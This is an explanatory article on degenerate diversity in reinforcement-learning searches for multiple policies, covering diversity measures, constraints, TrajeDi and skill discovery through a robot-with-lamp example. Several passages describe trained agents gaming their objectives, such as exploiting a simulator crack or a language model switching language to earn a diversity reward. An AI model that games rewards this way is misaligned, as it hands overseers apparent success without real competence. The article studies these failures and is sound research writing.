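# Degenerate diversity in reinforcement learning policy search

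## How a search for different policies works and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Most of its algorithms look for one good solution to a task, but some look for several and reward or require differences between them. These algorithms need a score for difference, and training raises that score in whatever way is easiest. Often this produces solutions that differ only in an unimportant detail, or that differ because most of them fail. This is degenerate diversity, a high diversity score without the different, competent ways of doing the task that the search was meant to find.

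### A robot, two doors and a lamp

A robot stands at the middle of one wall of a room laid out in squares. The opposite wall has two doors, one seven squares forward and three to the left, the other seven forward and three to the right. The robot has ten steps, exactly enough to reach either door. It also carries a lamp that it can switch on or off at every step, but the lamp has no effect on the task.

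The state is the situation at a given step, which here means the robot's square and whether the lamp is lit. An action is a move of one square together with a lamp setting. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. Running a policy for one episode of ten steps produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. The robot earns a reward of 1 for standing in a doorway after the tenth step and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward in an episode, averaged over any randomness. Many tasks also discount rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. State occupancy is how often a policy visits each state. For example, a robot that walks to the left door with the lamp lit spends a tenth of its time in each of ten lit squares.

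A diversity measure D scores how different two policies are. Ghasemi, Crafts and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Plans are Better than One*, compare occupancies by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For occupancies p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/m(x)] + ½ Σ q(x) log₂[q(x)/m(x)].

This measure runs from 0 for identical occupancies to 1 for occupancies with no state in common. Two policies that keep the lamp off, walk four squares straight ahead, and then head for different doors share four of their ten states and score 0.6. Two policies that follow the same path to the left door, one with the lamp on and the other with it off, share no states and score 1. The measure therefore rates the second pair as more different than the first, even though both policies in the second pair reach the same door.

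### Why anyone wants more than one policy

One reason to search for different policies is robustness. If someone locks the left door, a robot that has also learned to use the right one can carry on. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020) introduced SMERL, a method that learns several solutions to one task so that a robot can try each when conditions change. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues trained ten policies for a simulated walker, altered the simulation, ran each policy ten times and kept the best. When the alterations were large, the chosen policy collected 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained in the ordinary way. This gain depends on having alternatives to choose from, and later work found that they are often missing. In *Trajectory First* (2025), Braun, Auddy and Toussaint ran the DOMiNO method on a robot arm that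 steers a rod through a maze of obstacles. The method solved the task but found only a few of the possible routes.

Another reason to search for different policies is to give people a choice between them. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, give the example of a clinician deciding between several small doses of a drug and one large one. The clinician knows whether the patient will remember the small doses, but the reward does not include this. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue more generally that varied behaviour is the rational response to not knowing the reward exactly. They replace the single reward with a distribution over possible rewards and include each behaviour because it is best under one of them.

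Varied policies also serve as training partners. An agent that must cooperate with strangers learns more from partners with different habits, which is why *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) builds populations of them. A set of policies can also show what an agent might have learned, since two goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out. For example, a robot that always left by the left door in training may have learned "find a door" or "go left". *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict what an agent will do after training in such cases.

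These purposes call for different kinds of diversity. If a box may fall on one path to a door, a second path to the same door is a useful backup. The second path doesn't help a partner who only needs to know which door the agent will go to.

### Three ways to write the search

The oldest and simplest of the three adds a diversity bonus to the return J:

maximise J(π) + λ · D(π, other policies).

Masood and Doshi-Velez measure D to the nearest policy already found. Ghasemi and colleagues train the whole set at once and add λ times the average divergence between pairs to the average return. Both methods require choosing λ, which is hard. In Ghasemi's grid world of nine rooms, the average return fell slowly as λ rose, then sharply at about 8, where the best solution in some trials was to stop going to the goal. When Zahavy and colleagues varied the weight, their walkers switched abruptly from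 all diversity to all quality. The problem persists in newer work. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) warns that a summed reward can teach a robot to reach for different targets that are all wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues show that even a bonus whose optimum lies near the best return can rank a varied, low-reward policy above a high-reward one before the search reaches that optimum.

*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight on the task reward from theory. The weight starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 for every other policy that performs equally well and behaves identically. With three such policies the weight is negative, so training pushes the policy to lower its return. Similar policies are common early in training, and with this weight every run on a simulated humanoid collapsed. The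 paper fixes the weight at 1 instead.

The second form makes difference a condition of entry, a distance constraint:

maximise J(π_i) for every i, subject to D(π_i, π_j) ≥ δ for every pair.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, prefer a constraint to a bonus because a bonus can distort the task so much that the final policy is no longer a good solution to the original one. They acknowledge that the best permitted policy may lie exactly on the boundary, D = δ, and be only as close to an old policy as the constraint allows, rather than a natural solution to the task. The robot example shows that the constraint may require very little change. If δ = 0.5 and the first policy walks to the left door in the dark, a second policy can take the same path with the lamp lit for five of the ten steps. It scores 0.5, which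 satisfies the constraint, and loses no return.

The third form turns the second around. It maximises difference and puts the condition on the return, as a return floor:

maximise Diversity(π_1, …, π_n), subject to J(π_i) ≥ α · J_best for every i.

Here J_best is the best known return and α is a fraction such as 0.9. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) used this form, and DOMiNO developed it. In DOMiNO, the first policy trains on the task reward alone, and its return is the estimate of J_best. Every other policy has its own weight on the task reward, which rises while the policy is below the floor and falls once it is above, so there is no need to choose a fixed λ. One version also switches off the diversity reward when a policy is a chosen distance from its nearest neighbour, and pulls the two closer if they drift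 further apart.

A reward floor excludes the robot that never leaves the room, but it still allows policies that differ only with regard to the lamp, and it can remove real alternatives. Zhou and colleagues object that in games with several players, different stable ways of playing may earn very different rewards. If the right door gave a reward of 0.8, a floor of 0.9 would remove the only other strategy in the room, and policies could then differ only with regard to the lamp.

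### All together or one after another

Both constrained forms allow two schedules. A search can train all its policies together, in which case ten policies must satisfy 45 pairwise conditions at once. It can also train them one after another, so that the tenth policy must differ enough from the nine already fixed. The second schedule is greedy, so an early choice can make later ones worse.

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, prove that if D obeys the triangle inequality, a sequential search with the threshold halved to δ/2 collects at least as much total return as the best joint search with threshold δ, though its policies may be only half as far apart. Each policy already found rules out a zone of radius δ/2 around itself. Members of the best joint set lie at least δ apart, so no zone can contain two of them. When the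 sequential search picks its i-th policy, it has therefore lost at most i − 1 members of that set, and can get at least as much return as the i-th best member.

The theorem assumes that each step finds the true optimum, but real training does not. Sequential training still did better than joint training on a simple navigation task in the same 2023 paper. With four landmarks, it found 3.5 on average and joint training found 2.0. With five, the averages were 4.5 and 2.2. These results, however, have not settled which schedule is better. In 2026, Hedayatian and colleagues trained 32 humanoid policies together, pushing each away from its eight nearest neighbours. All 32 earned more than a tenth of the best return, and they spread far wider than independently trained policies.

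### The difference measured and the difference intended

Every one of these formulas contains D, a computable stand-in for the difference the searcher has in mind, such as another door, another treatment or another habit for a partner to cope with. Degenerate diversity arises when policies differ in D but not in the way the searcher intended. This can happen even when D is measured correctly. Teiletche and colleagues give the example of two cooks who walk different paths through a kitchen while both do nothing but carry onions. A population built by maximising differences in path will vary in its motion but may still lack the strategies that a cooperator needs to encounter.

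The searcher also intended the policies to be competent, and D usually doesn't measure competence. Hedayatian and colleagues compared their method with older ones on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, measuring diversity by how long each foot touched the ground. Two of the older methods at first looked far more diverse than the new one, but many of their policies stood nearly still and held different legs in the air. The researchers first filtered out policies that earned less than 10 per cent of the best return. These policies passed because Ant gives a bonus for survival, so the researchers had to raise the threshold to 25 per cent.

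Whether a difference is degenerate depends on what the searcher wanted it for. The same paper describes language models trained to solve mathematics problems in different ways, with a score for the use of code, self-checking, mathematical typesetting and formatted lists. Their solutions differed mostly in presentation and hardly in strategy. That would satisfy a reader who wanted a choice of styles, but not one who wanted several proofs.

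The robot can go wrong in all the ways that the research has turned up:

- Its controller has two codes for "forward", and two policies send different codes while tracing the same path.
- One policy lights the lamp and another does not.
- One policy spends its ten steps in the left corner and another in the right, and neither leaves the room.
- The door needs a second robot to hold it, and the policy cooperates with copies of itself but blocks the doorway once it recognises a stranger.
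- The policy slips through a crack in the wall that exists only in the simulator.
- The floor is slippery, and a poor policy happens to reach the door in the few runs that the searcher scores.

Measures that compare actions are vulnerable to the first of these problems. The second can affect methods that train a single policy to act differently for each label and score how well a classifier can guess the label from the states visited.

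### More policies than strategies

Some degenerate policies can be avoided, but no algorithm can avoid them all if it must return more policies than the task has real strategies. Suppose a task has k real strategies and the search must return n policies, with n greater than k. After counting one policy for each strategy the search has found, at least n − k policies remain. Each of these repeats a strategy already counted with a trivial change, fails at the task, or earns its reward in a way the designer did not mean to allow.

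The form of the search affects which kind of surplus policy it returns. Suppose a designer asks for three policies in the room with two doors. If D counts the lamp, the third policy will probably differ from one of the others only in what it does with the lamp, because that doesn't lower its return. If the designer rewrites D so that only the exit matters, the result depends on the form of the search. Under a distance constraint, the third policy has to stay in the room to be different, so it fails the task. Under a return floor, it has to use a door, so it duplicates one of the others. But if the simulator has a crack in the wall and rewards any exit, a policy that leaves through the crack satisfies both the constraint and the floor. A better measure and a stricter floor rule out the harmless kinds of surplus first, which makes the search relatively more likely to return the exploit.

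Ghasemi and colleagues came close to testing the argument in 2020. Their nine-room world has six combinations of doors that lead to the goal without going round in circles. In their sample trial, a search for four policies found four distinct routes, while a search for six found five and a near-copy of one of them. Average diversity fell as the set grew, and they conclude that the layout naturally limits how many meaningfully different policies exist. But there were six strategies available for the six policies, so a shortage of strategies does not explain the near-copy. They also point out that their optimiser stops at local solutions, so duplicates can appear before the strategies run out. This happened in Braun and colleagues' experiments, where policies for pushing a cube off a table tended to differ in the cube's final orientation even though four different directions were available.

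A searcher who knew k could ask for no more than k policies, but k is rarely known, and it depends on how finely policies are distinguished. The robot's seven forward moves and three sideways moves can come in 120 different orders, which makes 240 shortest paths to the two doors. Each path allows 1,024 lamp patterns, so there are 245,760 successful trajectories, but just two strategies if only the choice of door matters. *One Solution is Not All You Need* leaves open how many policies a given situation needs, and Fu and colleagues still leave it open three years later. In their football task with three attackers and one defender, their best method returned ten policies that contained 5.7 distinct passing routes on average. That average does not show whether the game allows only about six routes or many more.

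Growing the population until diversity stops rising may not reveal how many distinct behaviours are possible. In the 2026 humanoid experiments, Hedayatian and colleagues estimated the effective number of distinct behaviours in populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 policies, which scored 3.8, 5.2, 6.3 and 7.0. The curve flattens, but the total amount of training was fixed, so each policy in the largest population got an eighth as much training as each policy in the smallest. The score also depends on how far apart two behaviours must be to count as separate, a threshold the researchers chose. To know k, the number of distinct solutions, researchers generally have to build it into the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its study of language models with a graph-colouring puzzle that has exactly six valid answers,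 so anyone can count how many of the six a model still gives as training goes on.

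## Different actions that change nothing

Many diversity measures compare the actions that two policies choose in the same state. These measures are convenient because a policy already gives a probability for every action, and an algorithm can adjust those probabilities directly. The states that a policy visits are harder to work with because they also depend on how the environment responds. But a measure that ignores this response counts two actions as different even when they have the same effect, so a search that rewards different actions can return several policies that all have the same effect.

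### Measures that compare action probabilities

Fu and colleagues give these measures a general form:

D(π₁, π₂) = average over states s of d(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s)).

Here π(·|s) stands for the probabilities that a policy gives to all its actions in state s, and d scores how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. The average usually runs over the states that the two policies visit. For action probabilities p₁ and p₂ in one state, two common choices of d are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the cross-entropy:

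KL(p₁, p₂) = Σ p₁(a) ln[p₁(a)/p₂(a)]

H(p₁, p₂) = −Σ p₁(a) ln p₂(a).

Another measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, applied to actions instead of states. Here it uses natural logarithms, so its maximum for two policies is ln 2, about 0.69, instead of the 1 that base-2 logarithms would give.

The KL divergence and the cross-entropy have no maximum, and both are infinite if the first policy takes an action that the second never takes, however trivial the action is. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p₁, which measures how random the first policy is. A search that maximises KL therefore also makes new policies less random, which is usually undesirable in reinforcement learning. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues chose cross-entropy, summed over all the steps of a trajectory, for their 2022 method, Reward-Switching Policy Optimization (RSPO).

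Suppose an old policy walks the robot to the left door with the lamp off, and at every step assigns a probability of 0.01 to making the same move with the lamp lit. A new policy that takes the same path with the lamp lit scores −ln 0.01, about 4.6, at each of the ten steps, or 46 in all. A new policy that keeps the lamp off and turns towards the right door scores 4.6 at the turn, if the old policy also gave that move a probability of 0.01. Its scores after the turn are unpredictable, because the old policy never visited those squares in training and its probabilities there are arbitrary, so lighting the lamp is the more reliable way to get a high score.

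Comparing policies by their actions is still common. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests how well agents adapt to unfamiliar teammates, and measures the variety of those teammates by the share of states in which two policies choose different actions. It interprets a share of 1 as completely divergent behaviour, but two robots that send different codes for "forward" would also score 1. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares action distributions to test whether training runs from different random seeds produce similar behaviour. It uses only states that the method's own policies reach, which excludes differences in situations that rarely arise but still counts differences that have no effect.

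### Jitter, duplicate actions and idle players

Zhou and colleagues found a clear case of inflated diversity in the video game StarCraft II, on a map where two large war machines face 64 small attackers. They trained policies from different random seeds with no diversity pressure. The policies looked identical on screen but scored 0.981 for population diversity. This score is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between policies, so it is 0 when two policies are identical and approaches 1 as all the similarities approach 0. Three other methods produced two, three and four visibly different strategies, and each method scored 1.000.

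The researchers suspect small variations in timing are the cause. A unit that attacks and then moves looks the same to a human as one that moves and then attacks, but the action probabilities differ at each step. Nobody had optimised the 0.981 policies for diversity, so an action-based score can mislead even when researchers use it only to describe a finished population. Maximising the score during training would reward more of this jitter. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that increasing entropy, one of the most basic measures of behavioural diversity, makes actions more random but does not guarantee meaningful diversity.

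When some actions have the same effect, maximising the variety of an agent's actions can reduce the variety of its results. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) consider an agent with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. If the agent chooses all three equally often, its action entropy is at its maximum, ln 3 or about 1.10. But it reaches one state two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, so its next-state entropy is only 0.64. If it chooses each duplicate a quarter of the time and the remaining action half the time, its action entropy falls to 1.04 while its next-state entropy rises to the maximum, 0.69.

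Their remedy treats duplicates as one action. Where outcomes are deterministic, they define η(s, a) as the total probability that the policy gives to other actions with the same result as a. They then replace the usual entropy term, −ln π(a|s), with

−ln[π(a|s) + η(s, a)].

To find duplicate actions, Baram and colleagues train a model to guess which action led from one state to the next. If two actions could both have caused the same change, they are duplicates. The method was designed for exploration by a single policy, but the same idea can be used to compare policies by the next states they produce rather than the action codes they send. Two codes for "forward" then count as one. But the method cannot remove every trivial difference, because some of them change the state. A lit lamp is a different state from an unlit one, and a unit that attacks first is briefly in a different state from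 one that moves first, even if both end up in the same place.

In a team, the differences that a diversity measure detects can come from a member who contributes nothing. Fu and colleagues describe a match in Google Research Football, a simulated football game, in which one player stays far behind the attack. That player can take random actions without changing how the team plays, but a measure based on actions will still give the team a high diversity score. A designer could change the task reward to discourage this, but would have to do so separately for each game.

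The effect is easy to calculate for System Neural Diversity, a measure of how different the members of one team are. *Graph-SND* (2026) defines it as the average distance between action distributions over all pairs of agents:

SND = [2/(n(n − 1))] Σ d(i, j), summed over pairs i < j.

The distance d accounts for how far apart two actions are, so a slightly harder push counts as a slight difference. But suppose ten of eleven robots act identically and the eleventh spins its wheels in a corner, at distance d from each of the others. The eleventh belongs to 10 of the 55 pairs, so SND rises from 0 to about 0.18d, although the only new behaviour is useless.

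### How trivial differences reach the maximum

Comparing whole trajectories might seem safer than comparing single actions, since a different strategy should produce a different sequence of events. But so does any other change. For n policies with trajectory distributions P₁ to Pₙ and average M, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P₁, …, Pₙ) = (1/n) Σ KL(Pᵢ, M).

Suppose n robots take the same route to the left door, but each switches its lamp on at a different step. Each robot is deterministic, so it gives its own trajectory a probability of 1. No other robot produces that trajectory, so its probability under the average M is 1/n. Each KL term is then ln(1/(1/n)) = ln n, so their average is also ln n, the highest value that n policies can reach.

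Two robots that use different doors get a diversity score of ln 2, the maximum for two robots, and so do two that differ only in when the lamp comes on. Once a search has reached that maximum by varying the lamp, finding the second door doesn't raise the score. Ten steps allow 1,024 lamp patterns, so 1,024 robots can all take the same path and still reach their maximum of ln 1,024, about 6.93, if each uses a different pattern.

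*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at a single moment in the episode instead of learning another way to walk. According to the paper, teams make the problem worse because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of agents. A second robot with its own lamp would raise the number of lamp patterns from 1,024 to 1,048,576.

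The policies can also be stochastic. Suppose one robot lights its lamp with probability 0.6 at each step and another with probability 0.4, independently of earlier steps. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is only 0.02 at each step, but the trajectory-level divergence is 0.17 over ten steps and about 0.64 over a hundred. The maximum is 0.69, so a long enough episode almost always reveals which robot produced it.

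### TrajeDi and its action discount

Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021) wanted varied training partners for an agent that would later have to cooperate with strangers without practice. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, they warned that near-identical policies could saturate a trajectory-level objective by differing in a single action in a long sequence. To limit this problem, their measure, TrajeDi, compares policies around each step and gives less weight to actions further away in time.

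For policy i and step t of trajectory τ, it first calculates

δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = Π over steps t′ of πᵢ(aₜ′|sₜ′)^(γ^|t − t′|).

This is a product of the probabilities that policy i gives to the actions in the trajectory. The exponent γ^|t − t′| is 1 at step t itself and shrinks with distance from it, so distant actions have less influence. The action discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and is separate from the discount on rewards. If δ̄ₜ(τ) is the average of δᵢ,ₜ(τ) over all n policies and T is the number of steps, then

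JSD_γ = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ|πᵢ) (1/T) Σₜ ln[δ̄ₜ(τ)/δᵢ,ₜ(τ)].

When γ = 1, all actions count equally at every step, and the measure equals the trajectory-level divergence. When γ = 0, only the action at step t counts, so the measure compares policies one step at a time.

Suppose two robots follow fixed sequences of ten actions. One lights its lamp only at step 3 and the other only at step 7, so they differ at two steps. At γ = 0, each of the eight steps where they agree contributes ln 1 = 0. At each of the other two, a robot gives its own action a probability of 1, while the average probability across both robots is ½, so the step contributes ln 2. Averaged over all ten steps, the score is 0.2 ln 2, or about 0.14, which is well below the maximum of about 0.69 that the same robots reach at γ = 1.

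For deterministic robots like these, the improvement appears only when γ is exactly 0. The second robot has zero probability of taking the first robot's action at step 3, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. At any γ above 0, that one disagreement makes the whole product zero at every step and returns the score to ln 2.

Trained policies are usually less rigid, so the discount takes effect gradually. If the second robot gives the unexpected action a probability of 0.01, then at γ = 0.5 its factor in the product is 0.1 one step away and 0.87 five steps away, so the disagreement has little effect after a few steps. At γ = 0.9, which Zhou and colleagues used to test TrajeDi on StarCraft, the factor five steps away is still 0.07. They trained four policies on each of two maps and found three distinct strategies on the hard map and one on the easy map.

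Lupu and colleagues first tested TrajeDi in a one-step game in which one player chooses a row of a table and the other chooses a column. Many cells give the full reward, but one column gives it for two different rows, which makes that column the safest choice with an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained with TrajeDi populations reliably found it, while agents trained without the diversity term did only slightly better than chance with unfamiliar partners. A one-step game is a favourable test, though, because it has no long sequence of actions in which policies could differ trivially.

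In a longer version of the paper, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) applied TrajeDi to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. An agent that trained with a pool of partners averaged 23.66 out of 25 points when playing with separately trained players. Adding TrajeDi to the pool raised the average to 24.09.

Forkel and Foerster (2025), in *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*, used an ordinary learning algorithm and raised its bonus for random actions from the usual 0.01 to 0.05. Agents trained from different random seeds then played together better, by a significant margin, than agents from any earlier specialised method, including TrajeDi. Agents therefore do not need a deliberately diverse population to play Hanabi well with strangers, so TrajeDi's gain in points is weak evidence that its populations contained different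 strategies.

### A grid world where the local measure fails

Setting γ to 0 stops a single different action from making a whole trajectory count as new, but it still does not measure what the actions do. Fu and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a five-by-five grid, where an agent must get from the top left to the bottom right by moving only right or down. Two possible paths stay near the diagonal, while another follows the boundary. A person would say that the two diagonal paths are the most alike.

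| Measure | Two diagonal paths | Diagonal and boundary paths |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | infinite | infinite |
| Trajectory-level divergence (γ = 1) | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Share of disagreements (γ = 0) | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Distance between states visited | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The trajectory-level divergence gives both pairs the same score, since every pair of distinct deterministic trajectories reaches the maximum. The local measure reverses the order. The two diagonal policies disagree in 8 of the 16 states on their trajectories, while the diagonal and boundary policies disagree in only 2 of 16, the starting square counted once for each trajectory. Fu and colleagues report these as proportions. In TrajeDi's units they are ½ ln 2 and ⅛ ln 2, or about 0.35 and 0.09. An intermediate γ does not help either, because for deterministic policies every positive γ gives ln 2 for both pairs.

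Another weakness of the 1/8 score is that it depends on actions the policies never take. After the first square, the diagonal and boundary policies are in different parts of the grid, so the local measure has to compare what each would do in the other's squares. They happen to agree there in this example, but a policy can have any action in a square it never enters and still be optimal. Changing those unused actions would raise the score without changing either path.

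A measure based on distances between states ranks the pairs correctly. The version in the table calculates how far the squares of one path would have to move to coincide with those of the other.

### What happened in simulated football

Google Research Football was a harder test for Fu and colleagues because it has duplicate actions and, in two of the three situations they chose, eleven players to control. They trained four policies at a time and counted how many used different passing routes. In one comparison, they replaced the state distance in their method with cross-entropy between actions. In another, they kept a state-based measure but added all the players' actions to its input. The state-based columns below differ slightly because the two comparisons used different versions of the method.

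| Average number of distinct strategies among four policies | Three attackers, one defender | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds, no diversity pressure | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Cross-entropy between actions | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| State distance, first version | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| State distance, second version | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Second version with actions added | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

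In the corner situation, cross-entropy found 1.7 distinct strategies on average, compared with 3.0 for state distance and 2.0 for training from different random seeds. Adding actions to the state-based measure reduced its average from 2.7 to 1.0, meaning that all four policies in every run used the same strategy. This happened because the search could satisfy the measure with the actions of players who were not involved.

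With only three attackers, adding actions made no difference. That fits the explanation, since a small team has fewer idle players, but the experiment changed other things besides team size. Each average also comes from only three runs, and many have a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8, so the gap between 1.7 and 2.0 could easily be chance, though the fall from 2.7 to 1.0 is less likely to be. Fu and colleagues also tried TrajeDi on football, but it failed to converge with three attackers and needed too much memory with eleven.

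Action-based measures can work well where nearly every action matters. In the StarCraft maps that both research groups used, a team has only two units and both must fight. RSPO found four distinct winning strategies in four rounds on each map, using only action differences on the harder one. Fu and colleagues accept that the problem may also be absent in simulated walking, where the few actions are closely tied to the body's movement.

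Comparing the states that policies visit can also be unreliable. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, an agent had to reach one of four landmarks that moved to random places in each episode. RSPO found policies for all four, while a method that compared visited states did no better than repeated training from new seeds. The researchers suggest that state comparisons are less effective when the states already vary so much.

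### A bonus for rewards that earlier policies did not predict

Zhou and colleagues knew that a bonus for different actions might concentrate on changes that nobody could see. Their reply was to add a second bonus based on rewards. After training policy j, they train a model fⱼ to predict the reward for each state and action in that policy's trajectories. A later policy then receives a bonus equal to the model's squared error:

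bonus = |fⱼ(s, a) − r|²,

where r is the reward that the later policy actually gets. The error is small in situations that policy j visited often. It tends to be large where a new policy earns a kind of reward that the old one never encountered. RSPO pays these bonuses only on trajectories that are still too similar to an earlier policy, and trains on the task reward once they are different enough.

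The second bonus made a difference in Monster-Hunt, a two-player game on a five-by-five grid. A player who meets the monster alone loses 2 points, but players who meet it together gain 5 each. Apples offer a smaller, safer reward. The best strategy is to stay together and chase the monster, which is risky if the other player wanders off.

With the action bonus alone, 20 rounds of training produced players who ate apples and players who waited together in a corner or along an edge for the monster, but none who chased it. The grid has many places to wait, and policies that wait in different places take different actions while visiting similar states and earning similar rewards. The action bonus can therefore keep rewarding policies for waiting somewhere new. With both bonuses, RSPO found the chasing strategy as well as all the waiting ones.

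The reward bonus helps when different strategies earn different rewards, or earn them in different situations. In the room with two doors, a model trained only on visits to the left door may predict no reward at the right door, in which case a robot that earns a reward of 1 there gets a large bonus. But a different route to the left door earns the same reward as before, so the bonus does not help someone searching for a backup route.

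The robot can also collect a bonus for lighting the lamp if the model predicts the result badly because it was never trained on examples of the lamp lit.

Zhou and colleagues used the reward bonus selectively. They gave it a weight of 1 in Monster-Hunt, where the action bonus had a weight of 0.2. The reward bonus had a weight of only 0.05 on the easier StarCraft map, and zero on the harder map and in simulated walking. They warn that a bonus much larger than the task reward can make training unstable.

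### Comparing meanings and outcomes

Language models have a similar problem, because each of their actions is a token, a small piece of text. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares two ways to reward varied answers. One counts distinct four-token sequences, while the other uses a classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. On open-ended tasks the answers were about equally good, but rewarding distinct sequences produced much less variety in meaning. On mathematics problems, rewarding distinct sequences also led to lower accuracy than training with no diversity reward. The model often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

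A small change in how a reward defines "different" can have a large effect. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a program learns to ask questions that expose the mistakes of a model that interprets images, and it gets a reward for asking different types of question. When the researchers defined the type by the question's first word, the program merely swapped words such as "What" and "How", and lexical diversity was 0.16. When they used the first two words, such as "How many" or "What color", diversity rose to 0.53, but with four words it fell to 0.32.

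Teiletche and colleagues compare descriptions of play instead of actions. A language model describes different ways to play the game, and they measure diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of those descriptions. The language model then turns each description into a program that plays the game. The researchers point out that this measure also has a loophole, because nonsense can be very diverse. They therefore generate more descriptions than they need, keep the best ones, and watch the game to check whether each program does what its description says.

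They trained cooperators with these partners and compared them with cooperators from several older methods, including one that rewards entropy across a population's actions. In each of four games, they recorded the score with the worst of several unfamiliar partners. In two games, the action-entropy method scored slightly below ordinary seed-based training, with 0.68 against 0.71 and 0.98 against 1.04, while the cooperators trained with described partners scored 0.76 and 1.33. In a cooking game, the scores were 2.3 for action entropy, 0.0 for ordinary training and 31.2 for described partners, but the last figure had a standard deviation of 44.6 across runs. The results support comparing strategies instead of actions, but the methods differ in more than their diversity measures, so the results don't show that this choice caused the higher scores.

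A simple rule may be enough if whoever runs the search knows which outcomes matter. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) searched for ways to beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper in an ice hockey video game. Twenty ordinary training runs with different seeds produced only two patterns, a snap shot from the left in nine runs and a backhand shot from the right in eleven.

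The researchers then trained policies one after another, giving no reward for a goal if an earlier policy had scored with the same type of shot from within two metres of the same position. In ten rounds, they found both original patterns and eight more. The players could also make decoy movements with the puck, but using a different decoy before the same shot earned no reward.

The game's developers helped choose the two-metre limit, and that kind of knowledge is not available for every task. The rule also doesn't cover the approach to the shot, so it would reject a new route that ended in a familiar position with the same kind of shot. Some new routes appeared anyway. Two of the policies shot from almost the same place, but one used a backhand and the other a snapshot, so they had to skate in from opposite sides.

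## Differences confined to irrelevant features of the state

Comparing policies by states instead of actions still picks up differences that have nothing to do with the task, such as whether a lamp is lit. One widely used state-based score is especially vulnerable to this because it depends only on whether a classifier can tell behaviours apart, not on how far apart they are.

### A score with a ceiling

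Skill discovery trains a single policy that receives a label as well as the state and acts differently for each label. The behaviour under one label is called a skill. At the start of each episode, the program picks a label z at random, and the policy usually keeps it until the episode ends. A classifier called the discriminator is trained to predict the label from the states visited, and the policy receives a higher reward when the prediction is better. Many of these methods use no task reward, since their purpose is to collect behaviours that may help with later tasks. Others, including SMERL, add this reward to a task reward.

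The methods maximise the mutual information between states S and labels Z:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of a probability, so

I(S;Z) = E[ln p(z|s)] − E[ln p(z)],

where E stands for an average over the labels and the states they lead to. The true probability p(z|s) depends on how often every skill visits state s, which is hard to calculate, so the methods replace it with the discriminator's estimate q(z|s). The gap this leaves, E[ln p(z|s) − ln q(z|s)], is an average KL divergence and is never negative. Therefore

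I(S;Z) ≥ E[ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)],

and the expression in brackets becomes the policy's reward in each state:

r = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z).

With ten equally likely labels, p(z) is 0.1. If the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the reward is 1.61, and at 0.99 it is 2.29. For N labels, *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (Li, Blaes and colleagues, 2022) gives a reward of 0 for a discriminator that ignores the behaviour and ln N for a perfect one, which is about 2.30 for ten labels.

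Suppose ten skills each hold a crane's arm at a different height. If the sensors are accurate, the discriminator identifies the skill correctly every time, whether neighbouring heights differ by a centimetre or a metre. The reward is 2.30 in both cases, so it does not favour the more widely spaced skills.

Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the score can even be higher for a trivial difference than for a difference in route. If the robot's lamp has a dimmer, ten skills that follow the same path with ten different lamp settings earn 2.30 at every step, while skills that differ only in their route earn less on the squares where their paths overlap.

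### Nine centimetres or ten

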